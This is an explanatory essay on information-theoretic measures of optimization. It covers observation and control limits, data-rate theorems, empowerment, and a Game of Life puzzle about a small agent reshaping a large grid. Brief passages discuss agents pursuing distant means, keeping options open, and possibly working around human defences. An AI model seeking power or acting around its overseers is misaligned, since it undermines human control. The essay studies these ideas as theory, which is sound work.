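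The formula is a necessary condition for the decisions to be jointly optimal, but it can also hold when they are jointly poor. Suppose two hosts each write half the invitations to a party without talking to each other. Twenty guests would come if all the invitations named Friday, twelve if they all named Saturday, and none if the dates were split. If each host expects the other to write Saturday, each does best to write Saturday too, and they get twelve guests instead of twenty.

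All of this assumes a shared goal, which separate decisions may not have. On AXRP, Wentworth gave the example of a financial market that offers outsiders no sure profit but still has no utility function of its own. Suppose its traders begin with 100 shares each of Apple and Google and end up with 150 of each. They may then be willing to swap the shares one for one, or only two for one, depending on which traders grew rich. The group's preferences depend on its history as well as on what it owns. A company falls between the two friends and the market, because a cashier and an editor serve its goals but also have their own.

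## What observation adds to the power to steer

The two friends looking for a film and the cashier who learns that an item has become more expensive all act on what they have already found out. The theorem that bits of optimization can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next applies to an optimizer that acts without observing, and one that observes first can seem to violate it.

### A lamp with two switches

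Many staircases have one lamp and a switch at each end, and flipping either switch changes the lamp. Let $O$ be the switch upstairs, $A$ the switch downstairs and $Y$ the lamp:

$$Y = A \oplus O$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 0 (off) if the two switches are in the same position and 1 (on) if they differ. Someone has left $O$ up or down with equal probability.

An operator downstairs who can see neither $O$ nor the lamp has no control over the lamp, because it is on half the time whatever they do with $A$. An operator who can see $O$ has complete control, since they can turn the lamp off by setting $A$ to match $O$ and on by setting $A$ to differ.

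To count the bits, let the reference operator set $A$ by tossing a coin. The sighted operator wants the lamp off and always sets $A = O$. Since $O$ is random, $A$ is still up half the time, as in the reference world, so the divergence at $A$ is zero. But the lamp is now always off instead of off half the time, a divergence of 1 bit. The optimization seems to grow from 0 bits at $A$ to 1 bit at the lamp.

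This happens because $A$ is not a complete layer, since $O$ also affects the lamp. The theorem's proof requires the same channel in both worlds, but the channel from $A$ to $Y$ differs. When $A = 0$, the lamp is off half the time in the reference world and always off with the operator. The pair $(A, O)$ is a complete layer. Its four settings have probability 1/4 each in the reference world, and two of them have probability 1/2 each with the operator. The divergence at this layer is 1 bit, the same as at the lamp.

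The same repair works in general if the optimizer can't change $O$ and the reference action ignores $O$. The reference probability of a pair is then $Q(a)P(o)$, and the divergence splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{a,o} P(a,o) \log_2 \frac{P(a,o)}{Q(a)P(o)} = D(P(A) \,\|\, Q(A)) + I(A;O)$$

Applying the theorem to the pair gives the corrected bound:

$$D(P(Y) \,\|\, Q(Y)) \le D(P(A) \,\|\, Q(A)) + I(A;O)$$

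The target can receive the bits in the action plus the bits of information that the action carries about the observation. Suppose that the upstairs switch is at 0 three times out of four. An operator who always matches it sets $A$ to 0 three times out of four, so the distribution of $A$ is 0.189 bits away from a fair coin toss. The action also shares 0.811 bits with the observation $O$, for a total of 1 bit, and the lamp is always off. An operator who can't see the switch does best to leave $A$ at 0. The action then has 1 bit, but the lamp is off only three times out of four, so the target receives 0.189 bits.

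An unreliable view of $O$ adds less to the operator's power to steer. If $O$ is again a fair coin and the operator misreads it one time in ten, $A$ and $O$ share 0.531 bits, and the lamp also receives 0.531 bits.

Observation doesn't raise the total without limit. If the reference chooses uniformly among $2^k$ actions, the two terms add up to

$$k - H(A \mid O)$$

which is never more than $k$. However much the operator sees, a single switch can't apply more than 1 bit. The online game that accepts 36 million bits of key presses in an hour therefore obeys the same limit for a player who watches the screen as for one who plays blindfolded.

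### The million-bit lock

Wentworth used the exclusive-or example to introduce a general question: how many extra bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock? For this he measured optimization differently. Give the agent a goal $G$, in the form of a long string of random bits. The agent chooses its action from $G$ and $O$, and the action and $O$ together determine the outcome $Y$. The number of bits of optimization is then the most that the outcome can reveal about the goal:

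$$\max I(G;Y)$$

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the action. An agent that can bring about any of $2^k$ outcomes on demand scores $k$ bits. In Shannon's terms, the goal is a message, the action is its encoding, and $O$ is noise that the sender can see but the receiver can't. The lamp scores 0 bits for a blind operator and 1 for a sighted one.

Observing a single bit can add hundreds of bits to this measure, so Wentworth's conjecture that observing $N$ bits adds at most $N$ is false. Suppose the agent sends a 1,000-bit number, which arrives only if its last bit matches a coin toss $O$. Otherwise the receiver gets a zero. A sender who can't see the coin gets through half the time and conveys about 500 bits per message on average. A sender who sees the coin always matches it and conveys about 999 bits, because the coin fixes only the last bit.

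Wentworth's own counterexample is more dramatic. A channel carries messages of a million bits, but a random 50-bit password guards it. The action consists of a guess at the password and a message. If the guess is right, the message comes out at the other end, and if it is wrong, only zeros come out. Someone who doesn't know the password guesses it with probability $2^{-50}$, so the channel is worth about

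$$2^{-50} \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 10^{-9} \text{ bits}$$

Someone who knows it can send the full million. Each observed bit has added 20,000 bits on average.

In the password case, observation multiplies what the agent could do blind by two for each bit of the password. In the lamp case it can't be multiplying anything, because the blind operator starts from zero. The cases differ in what a wrong guess does. A wrong password produces zeros, which the receiver recognises as a failure and can ignore. A wrong guess at the upstairs switch produces the opposite of what the operator wanted, and nobody looking at the lamp can tell that the guess was wrong, so the wrong guesses cancel the right ones.

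### Counting policies

In an ordinary channel, the message affects the outcome only through the action, so one can ignore the message and consider only the action. This no longer works with observation. For example, the downstairs switch by itself doesn't change the odds that the lamp is on, even though the operator's goal determines whether it is.

The variable to count is the agent's whole policy, written $\pi$. The goal affects the outcome only through the policy, and the policy doesn't depend on what $O$ turns out to be, so

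$$\max I(G;Y) = \max I(\pi;Y)$$

The four policies for the lamp are always 0, always 1, copy $O$ and reverse $O$. Only the last two control the lamp, and choosing between them gives the full bit of control.

With $m$ actions and $n$ possible observations, there are $m^n$ policies, and specifying one takes $n \log_2 m$ bits. Each extra bit of observation doubles $n$ and so doubles the number of bits needed to specify a policy. Wentworth therefore thought that one observed bit might at most roughly double the bits of optimization, apart from cases like the lamp.

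A short argument supports him. Let $C$ be the blind capacity, and let $O$ be one fair bit. By a standard property of capacity, there is a distribution $M$ over outcomes from which no blind action's outcome distribution diverges by more than $C$ bits. That distribution is an equal mixture of the action's outcomes when $O = 0$ and when $O = 1$. Since $O$ carries only one bit, the two parts of the mixture diverge from $M$ by at most $C + 1$ bits on average, and neither diverges by more than $2C + 2$. A sighted policy picks an action for each value of $O$, so its outcomes are an equal mixture of two such parts. It therefore diverges from $M$ by at most $2C + 2$ bits, and the sighted capacity can't exceed that.

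The theorem about lost bits also holds when the policy is the first layer. It then needs no correction term, but the bound is looser. Compared with a random choice among the four policies, copying $O$ counts as 2 bits, but only 1 reaches the lamp. The other bit describes what the operator would have done if the upstairs switch had been in the other position. For the 50-bit password, almost all of a policy's description covers what the operator would have done if a different password had been set.

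Counting policies can also measure what an agent must know about how its environment works. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, consider an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, where all possible rules for moving between states are equally likely beforehand. They prove that anyone who learns a deterministic policy that is optimal for some non-constant reward gains exactly $n \log m$ bits of information about the environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, this is 20 bits. This equals the length of the policy's description because, when nothing favours one action over another beforehand, every policy is equally likely to be optimal. Real environments are not random draws of this kind, and someone who already knew most of the rules would learn less.

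### What it takes to use a lock

One objection to the password example was that locks are artificial, and that the world as a whole does not respond to a few magic words with enormous effects. Others disagreed, because knowing one small fact, which catalyst to use in the Haber process for making ammonia, lets people produce huge amounts of fertilizer and explosives.

*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, by the pseudonymous dr s (2023), follows this up by examining what else the owner of a password has to know. It models the world as a row of $N$ bits. Some stretches of the row hold the observation, the action and the target, and the laws of this world are a fixed program of small operations on the bits. All the operations are reversible, because physics at the smallest scale does not seem to destroy information. A lock therefore has to swap the message with the target's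 bits, since copying the message over them would erase what was there.

The simplest lock compares two bits and swaps two others if they match. With three-bit gates, this takes three gates and two bits of "fuel", which start in a known state and end up looking random. With a suitable four-bit gate, it takes one step and no fuel. The same comparison can control a swap of strings of any length, so even in a reversible world one observed bit can unlock any amount of optimization.

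But the agent also has to know that the lock exists and how it works. Describing a four-bit operation takes four addresses. In a row of about four million bits, each address is 22 bits long, so listing the operations that swap a million-bit message takes 88 million bits. Knowledge listed this way is always larger than the optimization it makes possible. However, a loop that repeats one instruction at a million neighbouring positions takes only about 108 bits to describe. The more regular the laws are, the more optimization a short description can make possible, and the laws of nature seem to be very regular.

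Ignorance of the laws also wears away what the agent knows about the state. If a share $u$ of the operations is unknown to it, they gradually scramble the bits it is relying on, and the number $n$ that it can still account for after $t$ operations falls as

$$n(t) = n(0)\, e^{-ut/N}$$

### Removing uncertainty

One for one does hold if "optimization" means removing entropy. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare two ways of controlling a system. An open-loop controller acts without any information about the system's current state, as a hand brake does. A closed-loop controller measures the state first. Let $X$ be the state beforehand, $X'$ the state afterwards and $C$ the setting that the controller chooses. Then

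$$H(X) - H(X') \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}$ is the most entropy that an open-loop controller can ever remove. Each bit that the controller gathers lets it remove at most one bit more.

A longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a proof that needs only a few steps:

1. Look only at the cases in which the controller chose one particular setting $c$. It did the same thing in all of them, so it acted like a blind controller on a system whose state has the distribution $P(X \mid c)$.
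2. In these cases it therefore removed at most $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}$ from the entropy $H(X \mid c)$.
3. Averaging over the settings gives $H(X' \mid C) \ge H(X \mid C) - \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}$.
4. Not knowing the setting can only increase the uncertainty about the final state, so $H(X') \ge H(X' \mid C)$.
5. Since $H(X) - H(X \mid C) = I(X;C)$, the theorem follows.

Their main example is equivalent to the staircase lamp. A controller may leave a bit alone or flip it. Neither action reduces entropy by itself, so the blind term is zero, and the controller can remove at most as many bits of entropy as it reads. With a fair bit and a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, the controller reads 0.531 bits and removes 0.531. If the bit is 0 three times out of four, the controller reads 0.412 bits with the same sensor but removes only 0.342.

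The blind term needs care, as *Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, emphasises, because the maximum is over all starting distributions and not just the actual one. Suppose a system's state is a string of five bits. If the controller enters the same string, the state becomes 00000, and otherwise it becomes one of the other 31 strings at random. The state is equally likely to start as 11111 or 00001. A controller that sees which one it is reads 1 bit, always gets 00000, and so removes 1 bit of entropy. A blind controller can do no better than guess between the two. It is wrong half the time, so the entropy rises from 1 bit to 3.48.

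One observed bit has made a difference of 3.48 bits compared with blind control from the same start. The theorem still holds because its baseline is the best blind control from any start. A blind controller that starts from a known string can always enter that string, which leaves the entropy at zero. The largest entropy reduction under blind control is therefore 0 bits, and the limit with one observed bit is 1 bit. The slogan "one bit of entropy for one bit of information" is true only with this generous baseline.

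The theorem can also show that a system must be observing something. *Proof Explained* uses a version of the game in which a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged. A blind policy can then remove at most 1 bit of entropy. A policy that sees the first four digits and guesses that the fifth is 1 reduces the entropy of a random string from 5 bits to 2.83. An outsider who knew only this reduction and the blind maximum could conclude that the policy had read at least 1.17 bits, though it actually read 4. If the outsider tests the same policy on strings that all end in 1, it removes all 4 bits of entropy, and the minimum they can infer rises to 3.

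### Narrowing an outcome and choosing it

In Wentworth's password example, observing 50 bits adds a million bits of optimization, while Touchette and Lloyd allow at most one extra bit of entropy reduction per bit observed. The two results are compatible because entropy reduction measures how far the agent narrows down the outcome, whereas Wentworth's measure counts how many outcomes the agent can choose between.

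If the output shows zeros until someone enters the password, it is already almost perfectly predictable for a blind operator. Someone who knows the password can replace the zeros with any message they like, and the output is then just as predictable as before. Seeing the password removes practically no entropy, but it gives them a choice among $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ outcomes. Conversely, a system that always ends in the state 00000, whatever anyone does, removes up to five bits of entropy and offers no choice. In the lamp example, narrowing the outcomes and choosing among them both amount to exactly one bit, so the two can't be told apart there.

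The theorem also holds for a variation on the lock, but it hardly restricts anything there. Suppose the output holds a million random bits until someone unlocks it. Someone who reads the 50-bit password can then remove a million bits of entropy. The blind maximum covers every starting distribution, including those in which the password is always the same. A blind controller built for that password would type it in and remove the million bits too. The theorem therefore permits a reduction of 1,000,050 bits.

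Letting the blind controller have the best start also makes a goal-directed version of the theorem nearly trivial. This version replaces entropy with Wentworth's expected description length, which falls as expected utility rises. A commenter noticed that the information term then disappears, and that no sighted controller can achieve a larger improvement than the best blind controller with the best start. A sighted controller's improvement is an average over state-action pairs, so it can't exceed the improvement from the best pair. A blind controller achieves that improvement if it starts in that state and always takes that action. Delvenne and Sandberg have extended the original theorem to other convex measures of cost, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021).

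The KL divergence reflects both narrowing and choosing, because it compares the outcome with a fixed reference. Let the reference operator enter a random guess and a random message. Any particular message, other than all zeros, then comes out with probability

$$2^{-50} \times 2^{-1{,}000{,}000} = 2^{-1{,}000{,}050}$$

An operator who knows the password and sends that message makes the outcome certain, which is 1,000,050 bits of optimization. The corrected bound gives the same number, adding 1,000,000 bits from the choice of message to the 50 bits that the typed password shares with the real one. The typed password adds nothing by itself because it is as random as the real one.

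An operator who sends the same message with a random guess also puts 1,000,000 bits into the action, but only about a billionth of a bit arrives:

| | Knows the password | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Bits in the action | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Bits shared with the password | 50 | 0 |
| Most that could arrive | 1,000,050 | 1,000,000 |
| Bits that arrive at the output | 1,000,050 | 0.000000001 |

Seeing the password raises the limit on how much optimization could get through by only 50 bits, but it raises the amount that does get through by a million bits. The message already contained those million bits, but without the password the lock destroyed nearly all of them. The best answer to Wentworth's question seems to be that an observed bit adds at most one bit to the most optimization an optimizer could apply, but can add far more to the amount it does apply.

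### A quantity that doubles

The operator of the lamp needs to look only once, but keeping an unstable system under control requires a steady supply of information. In Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method for holding a chaotic system near a cycle, small deviations grow by an average factor of $2^\lambda$ per step. Touchette and Lloyd showed that, if every available action lets deviations grow by at least this factor, a controller must gather at least $\lambda$ bits per step. To keep the system within an interval of a given width, the controller's sensor must locate the system to within $2^{-\lambda}$ times that width.

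Tests of the method on a simulated chaotic system used four targets, for which $\lambda$ ranged from 0.25 to 0.79 bits, and about 10,000 trajectories per target. The method came close to the limit with a sensor that rounds its reading to a grid, but did clearly worse with one that adds Gaussian noise.

Control engineers know the general result as the *data-rate theorem*. To see how it works, take a quantity $z$ that doubles at every step, like the tilt of a broom that someone is balancing on one hand:

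$$z_{t+1} = 2 z_t + u_t + w_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the controller's push and $w_t$ a disturbance that can fall anywhere in a range of width $d$. Suppose the controller knows that $z$ lies in an interval of width $W$. A report of $R$ bits can divide this interval into $2^R$ equal parts and identify the right one. The controller pushes the middle of that part towards zero, but the remaining uncertainty doubles and the disturbance adds to it:

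$$W_{\text{next}} = \frac{2W}{2^R} + d$$

With one bit per step, the two factors of 2 cancel, and the uncertainty grows by $d$ at every step. With two bits, it settles at $2d$. At a rate slightly above one bit, it settles at a larger value. The controller therefore needs more than one bit per step to keep the uncertainty bounded, however strongly it can push.

*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) states the theorem for linear systems without noise. The smallest sufficient capacity is the sum of the logarithms of the system's unstable eigenvalues, which are the factors by which its independent parts grow. If one part doubles at every step, another triples and a third halves, the limit is $\log_2 2 + \log_2 3 = 2.58$ bits per step, because the shrinking part adds nothing to the sum. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear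 systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) explains that the critical rate depends only on the product of the growth factors, not on how the parts interact. Nonlinear systems are more complicated because holding such a system near a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilizing it from every starting point are different problems.

When the link to the controller is noisy, capacity is no longer the right measure of it. Suppose each report can be as detailed as one likes but is lost with probability $p$. Every lost report lets the error double, so a run of $k$ losses multiplies the squared error by $4^k$. Such runs have probability $p^k$, so the average squared error stays finite only if $4p < 1$. A link that loses 30% of its reports therefore cannot keep it finite, even if the other 70% carry thousands of bits each. Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity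 for stabilization* replaces ordinary capacity with anytime capacity, which takes delay into account. It is the highest rate at which data can be sent while the controller's chance of being wrong about any past report keeps falling exponentially over time.

For an optimizer far from its target, the data-rate theorem makes the channel that carries observations back as important as the one that carries actions out. Suppose reports on the doubling quantity pass through ten of the clerks who each miscopy one bit in ten. Each entry then delivers about 0.008 bits, so the controller needs at least 120 entries per step to get one bit. If the clerks also take ten steps to pass a report along, the controller can't respond to a disturbance until it has doubled many times. The uncertainty about $z$ then never falls below $2{,}047\,d$, compared with $d$ for a controller that gets perfect reports immediately.

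## Agents that reshape the wider world and agents that stay local

Few systems have a reliable channel to distant variables, and fewer still have one that brings reports back. Wentworth's interest in optimization at a distance rests on this scarcity. A commenter on his 2022 essay asked about an agent that cares only about things very close to itself. Wentworth answered that if it had no interest in distant things, even as a means to something else, it would stay in its own small corner and mostly not matter to him. He never wrote out the argument behind this answer, but his essay and comments suggest four steps:

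1. Noise destroys most influence on the way to a distant variable, so only a few features of an optimizer's outputs still affect it.
2. Steering a distant variable into a small target therefore takes many outputs that work together.
3. Outputs rarely work together by accident.
4. A system that doesn't steer distant variables makes little difference to the rest of the world.

The agents that reshape the wider world may be the ones that steer distant things, but each step of the argument for this is partly right.

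### Outputs that work together

Most channels lose most of the information that enters them, although a film can pass through a hundred error-correcting servers intact. An optimizer's outputs need little coordination if other people have already built the machinery, as when a short message starts an AI on a remote server. Without that machinery, the outputs have to support each other.

Suppose 1,001 separate rows of clerks each copy a bit ten times in sequence, with a 10% chance of error in each copy, and the target is the majority of the final entries. If the first entries are random, the majority is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If an optimizer writes 0 at the start of every row, each final entry is 0 with a probability of only 0.554, but the majority is 0 about 99.97% of the time. For the majority to be 0 with 90% probability, at least 688 of the first entries must be 0, and random entries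 would include that many 0s less than once in $10^{31}$ attempts.

That figure holds only if the accidents are independent. If the first clerks all use the same stamp and it jams on 0, every first entry is 0 and so is the distant majority, although nobody aimed for that result. A single physical cause often has many effects in the same direction, so outputs can combine by accident to produce a distant result.

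### What an asteroid and the sun lack

The animals alive today are very different from those that would exist if the asteroid that struck what is now Mexico 66 million years ago had missed. Measured against a world without the impact, the asteroid applied an enormous number of bits of optimization to things far away in space and time. But like a jammed stamp, it didn't steer anything. The Earth moves by its own width in about seven minutes, so if the asteroid had crossed the Earth's orbit a little earlier or later, it would probably have missed, and it had no way to correct its course.

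The sun has kept the Earth from freezing for billions of years, but if the Earth were twice as far away, it would receive a quarter of the sunlight, and the sun would not brighten to make up for this. The sun does correct some changes inside itself. If fusion in its core speeds up, the core expands and cools, which slows fusion down again. The sun therefore regulates its own output, but not the vast effects that output has far away.

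These cases show that influence isn't enough for optimization. The theory also needs robustness, a condition Wentworth said his essay left out. A system steers a target robustly if it adjusts its outputs when the surroundings change, so that the target still ends up in the same small set of states.

*Agent*, an essay by the research group Dovetail, also concludes from this condition that a system needs some kind of model of its surroundings to succeed in a wide variety of them. Actions that bring the world closer to a goal in some surroundings would take it further away in others, so the system must use information about which surroundings it is in. The model can be tiny. The operator of the staircase lamp needs only one bit, the position of the other switch, so robustness in a narrow range of surroundings doesn't require anything resembling thought.

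The surroundings have to change before the decision is made, because the gunner would have aimed elsewhere if the tower had stood elsewhere, but a cannonball already in flight can't adjust. Robustness also comes in degrees. A party host can handle a closed road by sending new directions, but probably can't handle an earthquake.

### The bacterium and its sugar

Wentworth argued that *E. coli* steers its own future state, in reply to the objection that it only follows a gradient at its own surface. A rock's future state is just as distant, but bacteria and rocks differ in robustness. The bacteria end up around the sugar cube wherever someone drops it, whereas a broken rock does not repair itself.

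The test of moving the sugar also avoids a difficulty that Wentworth described on AXRP. Biologists talk about *E. coli* as gathering information and making decisions, but their models of it are just systems of equations for its chemistry, and nobody has a method for inferring goals from those equations.

Under Wentworth's reply, the bacterium is still only a short-range optimizer. A single swim lasts about a second, and the decision to continue or tumble affects little beyond the cell's position shortly afterwards. Optimizing at some distance from the current decision is very common among living things and does not by itself make them reshape the world.

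### Local goals and distant means

The commenter who asked about agents with nearby goals suggested that an agent trying to keep nearby things as they are will nearly always have to steer distant things too, because nearby things depend on the rest of the world.

How much of the wider world an agent has to affect depends largely on how long its goal lasts. Suppose a machine's only goal is to keep one room at 21 °C, which takes a kilowatt of heat. For an evening, it needs a heater and a few kilowatt-hours. For a thousand years, it needs almost nine million kilowatt-hours, or the energy in more than a thousand tonnes of coal. It also needs a roof that lasts, replacements for its own worn parts, and some assurance that the neighbours won't demolish the building. Although the goal concerns only one room, pursuing it for that long involves mines, railways and the town council.

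A result by Alexander Turner and colleagues supports the same conclusion. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that optimal agents prefer actions that keep many future options open, provided that the environment has certain symmetries and the reward is uncertain. The result doesn't cover every goal. For example, a machine that has to keep the room warm for only one evening gains nothing from a mine.

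Wentworth's claim that an agent without distant goals mostly doesn't matter is therefore reasonable only if, as he specifies, the agent also doesn't steer distant things as a means to its local goals. Even then, it can have distant side effects, as when smoke from the coal drifts beyond the town even though the machine has no use for smoke. The asteroid also mattered a great deal without steering anything. If a system doesn't steer things at a distance, we have reason to expect that it won't work around our defences, but it could still do harm.

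### Empowerment

How far an agent's influence reaches is also different from how much it controls. Someone who phones a friend abroad to say yes or no sends one bit across the world. A child who arranges twenty shells on a beach, each face up or face down, controls twenty bits until the next tide.

*Empowerment* measures how much an agent could affect its future at a chosen time. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because they like to be prepared. Formally, the empowerment of an agent in state $s$ is the capacity of the channel from its next $n$ actions to what it senses afterwards:

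$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{P(a_1, \dots, a_n)} I(A_1, \dots, A_n;\, S_{n+1} \mid s)$$

The channel describes what happens when the agent sets its actions, in the sense of the do-operator. Empowerment is a maximum over every way of choosing those actions, so it measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of states that the agent can reach and tell apart. On an empty grid, an agent that can stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring squares can reach 5 squares in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its empowerment is 2.3, 3.7 and 5.9 bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put such an agent in a 10-by-10 maze. Its five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 squares), depending on where it started.

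With a very long horizon, the differences between squares disappear. After 100 steps, the agent in the maze could be on any square wherever it started, so Salge and colleagues give every square the same empowerment of $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, found a mostly flat map at 32 steps in their own grid. They replaced the single horizon with a weighted sum over many horizons, in which longer ones count for less:

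$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \lambda^k\, \mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s)$$

This keeps the map from becoming flat, but the factor $\lambda$ determines how much the distant future counts. Ji and colleagues make a similar choice by measuring the state at a random moment. That moment comes 9 steps later on average with a discount factor of 0.9, and 99 steps later with 0.99.

According to *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), an agent that maximizes empowerment over a short horizon will generally act differently from one that maximizes it over a long horizon. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) suggests that a system's dynamics alone may give rise to a characteristic horizon, but the result comes from linear control.

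In this definition, the agent can keep acting until just before the end, so a long horizon is not the same as a long distance. Measuring how far one decision reaches requires the agent to act and then wait. Suppose a walker on a beach can either set eight light shells face up or face down, or set two heavy stones, each with its one painted side up or down. Every hour, the wind turns each shell over with probability 0.1, while the stones stay as they are.

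| Hours of waiting | Bits from the shells | Bits from the stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 2 |

The shells give the walker more influence over the next two hours, and the stones give more from the third hour on. But if the walker can come back at the last minute and rearrange the shells, they give 8 bits at every horizon. That figure doesn't measure reach, because it depends only on the last decision.

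Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv placed an agent in an open grid with a box in the middle. When the agent could both push and see the box, its empowerment was higher near the box, because there it could bring about more states that it could tell apart. When it could push the box but not see it, its empowerment was the same everywhere. An infection that someone passes on unknowingly therefore doesn't count towards their empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) instead lets the modeller select which components of the future state to count. If we select one distant variable and use the agent's whole policy as the input, we get the measure Wentworth used to study how much optimization an observed bit makes possible.

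### Influence without the desired result

Even a large capacity may be useless to the agent that has it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals who can act three times, and a robot assistant that decides what responds to the person. In one arrangement, the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each step, but can't reach any of the goals. This gives $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. In the other, the switches are frozen and the person can go to any goal. The person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps or never reach any, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits of empowerment, although the person is certain to achieve whichever goal they have. An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment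 would choose the first arrangement.

In another of their examples, a device gives a person whichever of two things they ask for 90% of the time, and otherwise gives nothing. If somebody rewires it to swap the two things, the person never gets what they asked for, but the outcome still reveals 0.9 bits about what they wanted, because swapping the labels on the goals doesn't change the mutual information. A person who knew about the rewiring could ask for the opposite, which is again a matter of robustness.

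Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random states in which every possible outcome was somebody's goal and nothing was rewired. They compared the states in groups of 50. The state with the highest empowerment was also the one whose outcomes revealed most about the person's goal in only 57.8% of the groups.

Having influence is also different from using it. Ji and colleagues call the most influence an agent could exert from a state its *potential* empowerment, and the amount a particular set of policies does exert its *effective* empowerment. A hiker on a mountain peak has potential empowerment because there are many trails to choose from, and uses it by walking down one of them. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) explains that potential empowerment measures how good a state is, while effective empowerment measures how good a set of policies is from that state.

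Ji and colleagues proved that in worlds with finitely many states, high potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a reward that becomes known later, if the distribution of possible rewards favours no particular direction. Without that condition, an empowered state may give no such ability. In continuous worlds, empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the ability to adapt is arbitrarily small. Steering a distant variable therefore requires bits that reach it, but how useful those bits are depends on which differences they control.

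### Distance or size

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring empowerment per joule, which is an agent's influence relative to the energy it uses. David Johnston, commenting on Wentworth's 2022 essay, compared influence with the agent's size instead. He and Wentworth had similar intuitions about which optimizers matter, but Johnston thought of them as systems that affect parts of their environment that are large compared with the agent.

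He had sketched a definition in terms of evolution. An organism $O$ is a small piece of the world at time 0, and a feature $F$ is a large and obvious piece of the world at a later time $t$. The organism is influential if its presence makes a big difference to some such feature:

$$\left| P(F_t \mid O \text{ present at } 0) - P(F_t \mid O \text{ absent at } 0) \right| \text{ is large}$$

A field with two rabbits in it will later be full of rabbits and have much less grass, while the same field without rabbits will still be mostly grass. Johnston prefers influence to evolutionary fitness because fitness can describe a world in which nothing changes. If the world has always been full of identical rabbits and always will be, the rabbits are fit, but there is nothing to explain.

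He pointed out that an agent's size makes no difference in Wentworth's account, because the information lost over a given distance is the same for a large agent as for a small one. Size mattered to him mainly because it affects how likely such an agent is to arise.

The criteria of size and distance often give different results. Someone who persuades an archivist overseas to correct one letter in a manuscript has a distant but tiny effect. A government that changes a tax affects millions of people, but they live inside the country, so the effect may not be large compared with the agent. The effect is still far from the decision, since it passes through offices, payrolls and shops. Size is closer to what we mean by reshaping the world, while distance better indicates which effects are hard to produce without aiming for them.

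Johnston acknowledged that he hadn't worked out what makes a piece of the world small or large. He also thought that "big features" would require a distinction between microscopic and macroscopic states, which Wentworth's theory already seemed to him to have in the Telephone Theorem. Johnston's definition needs robustness as much as Wentworth's does, because an asteroid ten kilometres wide, with about one two-billionth of the Earth's volume, counts as extremely influential under it.

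### A small corner of the Game of Life

*Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (Flint, 2021) poses a precise puzzle about the relation between a small agent and a large world. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Every other cell is off at the next step. These rules are enough to build a computer out of cells.

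Flint imagined a grid of $10^{30}$ by $10^{30}$ cells. A designer may choose the starting state of a corner of $10^{20}$ by $10^{20}$, which is one part in $10^{20}$ of the area. The other cells start at random, and the designer doesn't see them. Flint asked whether the designer can choose the corner so that, after $10^{60}$ steps, the whole grid looks like a giant smiley face. Influence can travel one cell per step, so it has plenty of time to cross the grid.

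The corner has $2^{10^{40}}$ possible starting states, while the grid has $2^{10^{60}}$ possible states, so for any given background, the corner cannot produce most final states. Flint therefore asks only that the final state closely resemble a simple picture. As with the 800-bit message, the number of starting states limits only how many futures the designer can choose among.

Flint suggested that the designer might succeed by building an AI in the corner, with sensors, hypotheses about its surroundings and the ability to grow. This would be very hard, because flipping almost any "on" cell in a typical Life computer breaks it, and a large machine can move only by rebuilding itself somewhere else. Flint's *AI hypothesis* is that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so through perception, cognition and action like those of an AI. He requires that the pattern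 be able to arrange matter into any simple shape, such as a smiley face. This excludes supernovas, which affect vast regions but can't arrange matter in this way.

The random part of the grid soon settles into "ash", a scatter of small patterns that stay the same or repeat, as a commenter on *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* explained. Rival machines are very unlikely to arise there, because a given pattern of about 200 cells should appear only about once among $10^{60}$ random cells, and 200 cells are far too few for a machine that does anything clever. Flint allowed for rare exceptions by requiring success on only 99% of backgrounds. The main difficulty is therefore clearing the ash. By October 2021, experiments by Life enthusiasts had made this look much more likely, though they had not proven it, and one enthusiast thought a very slow builder might succeed more than 99% of the time.

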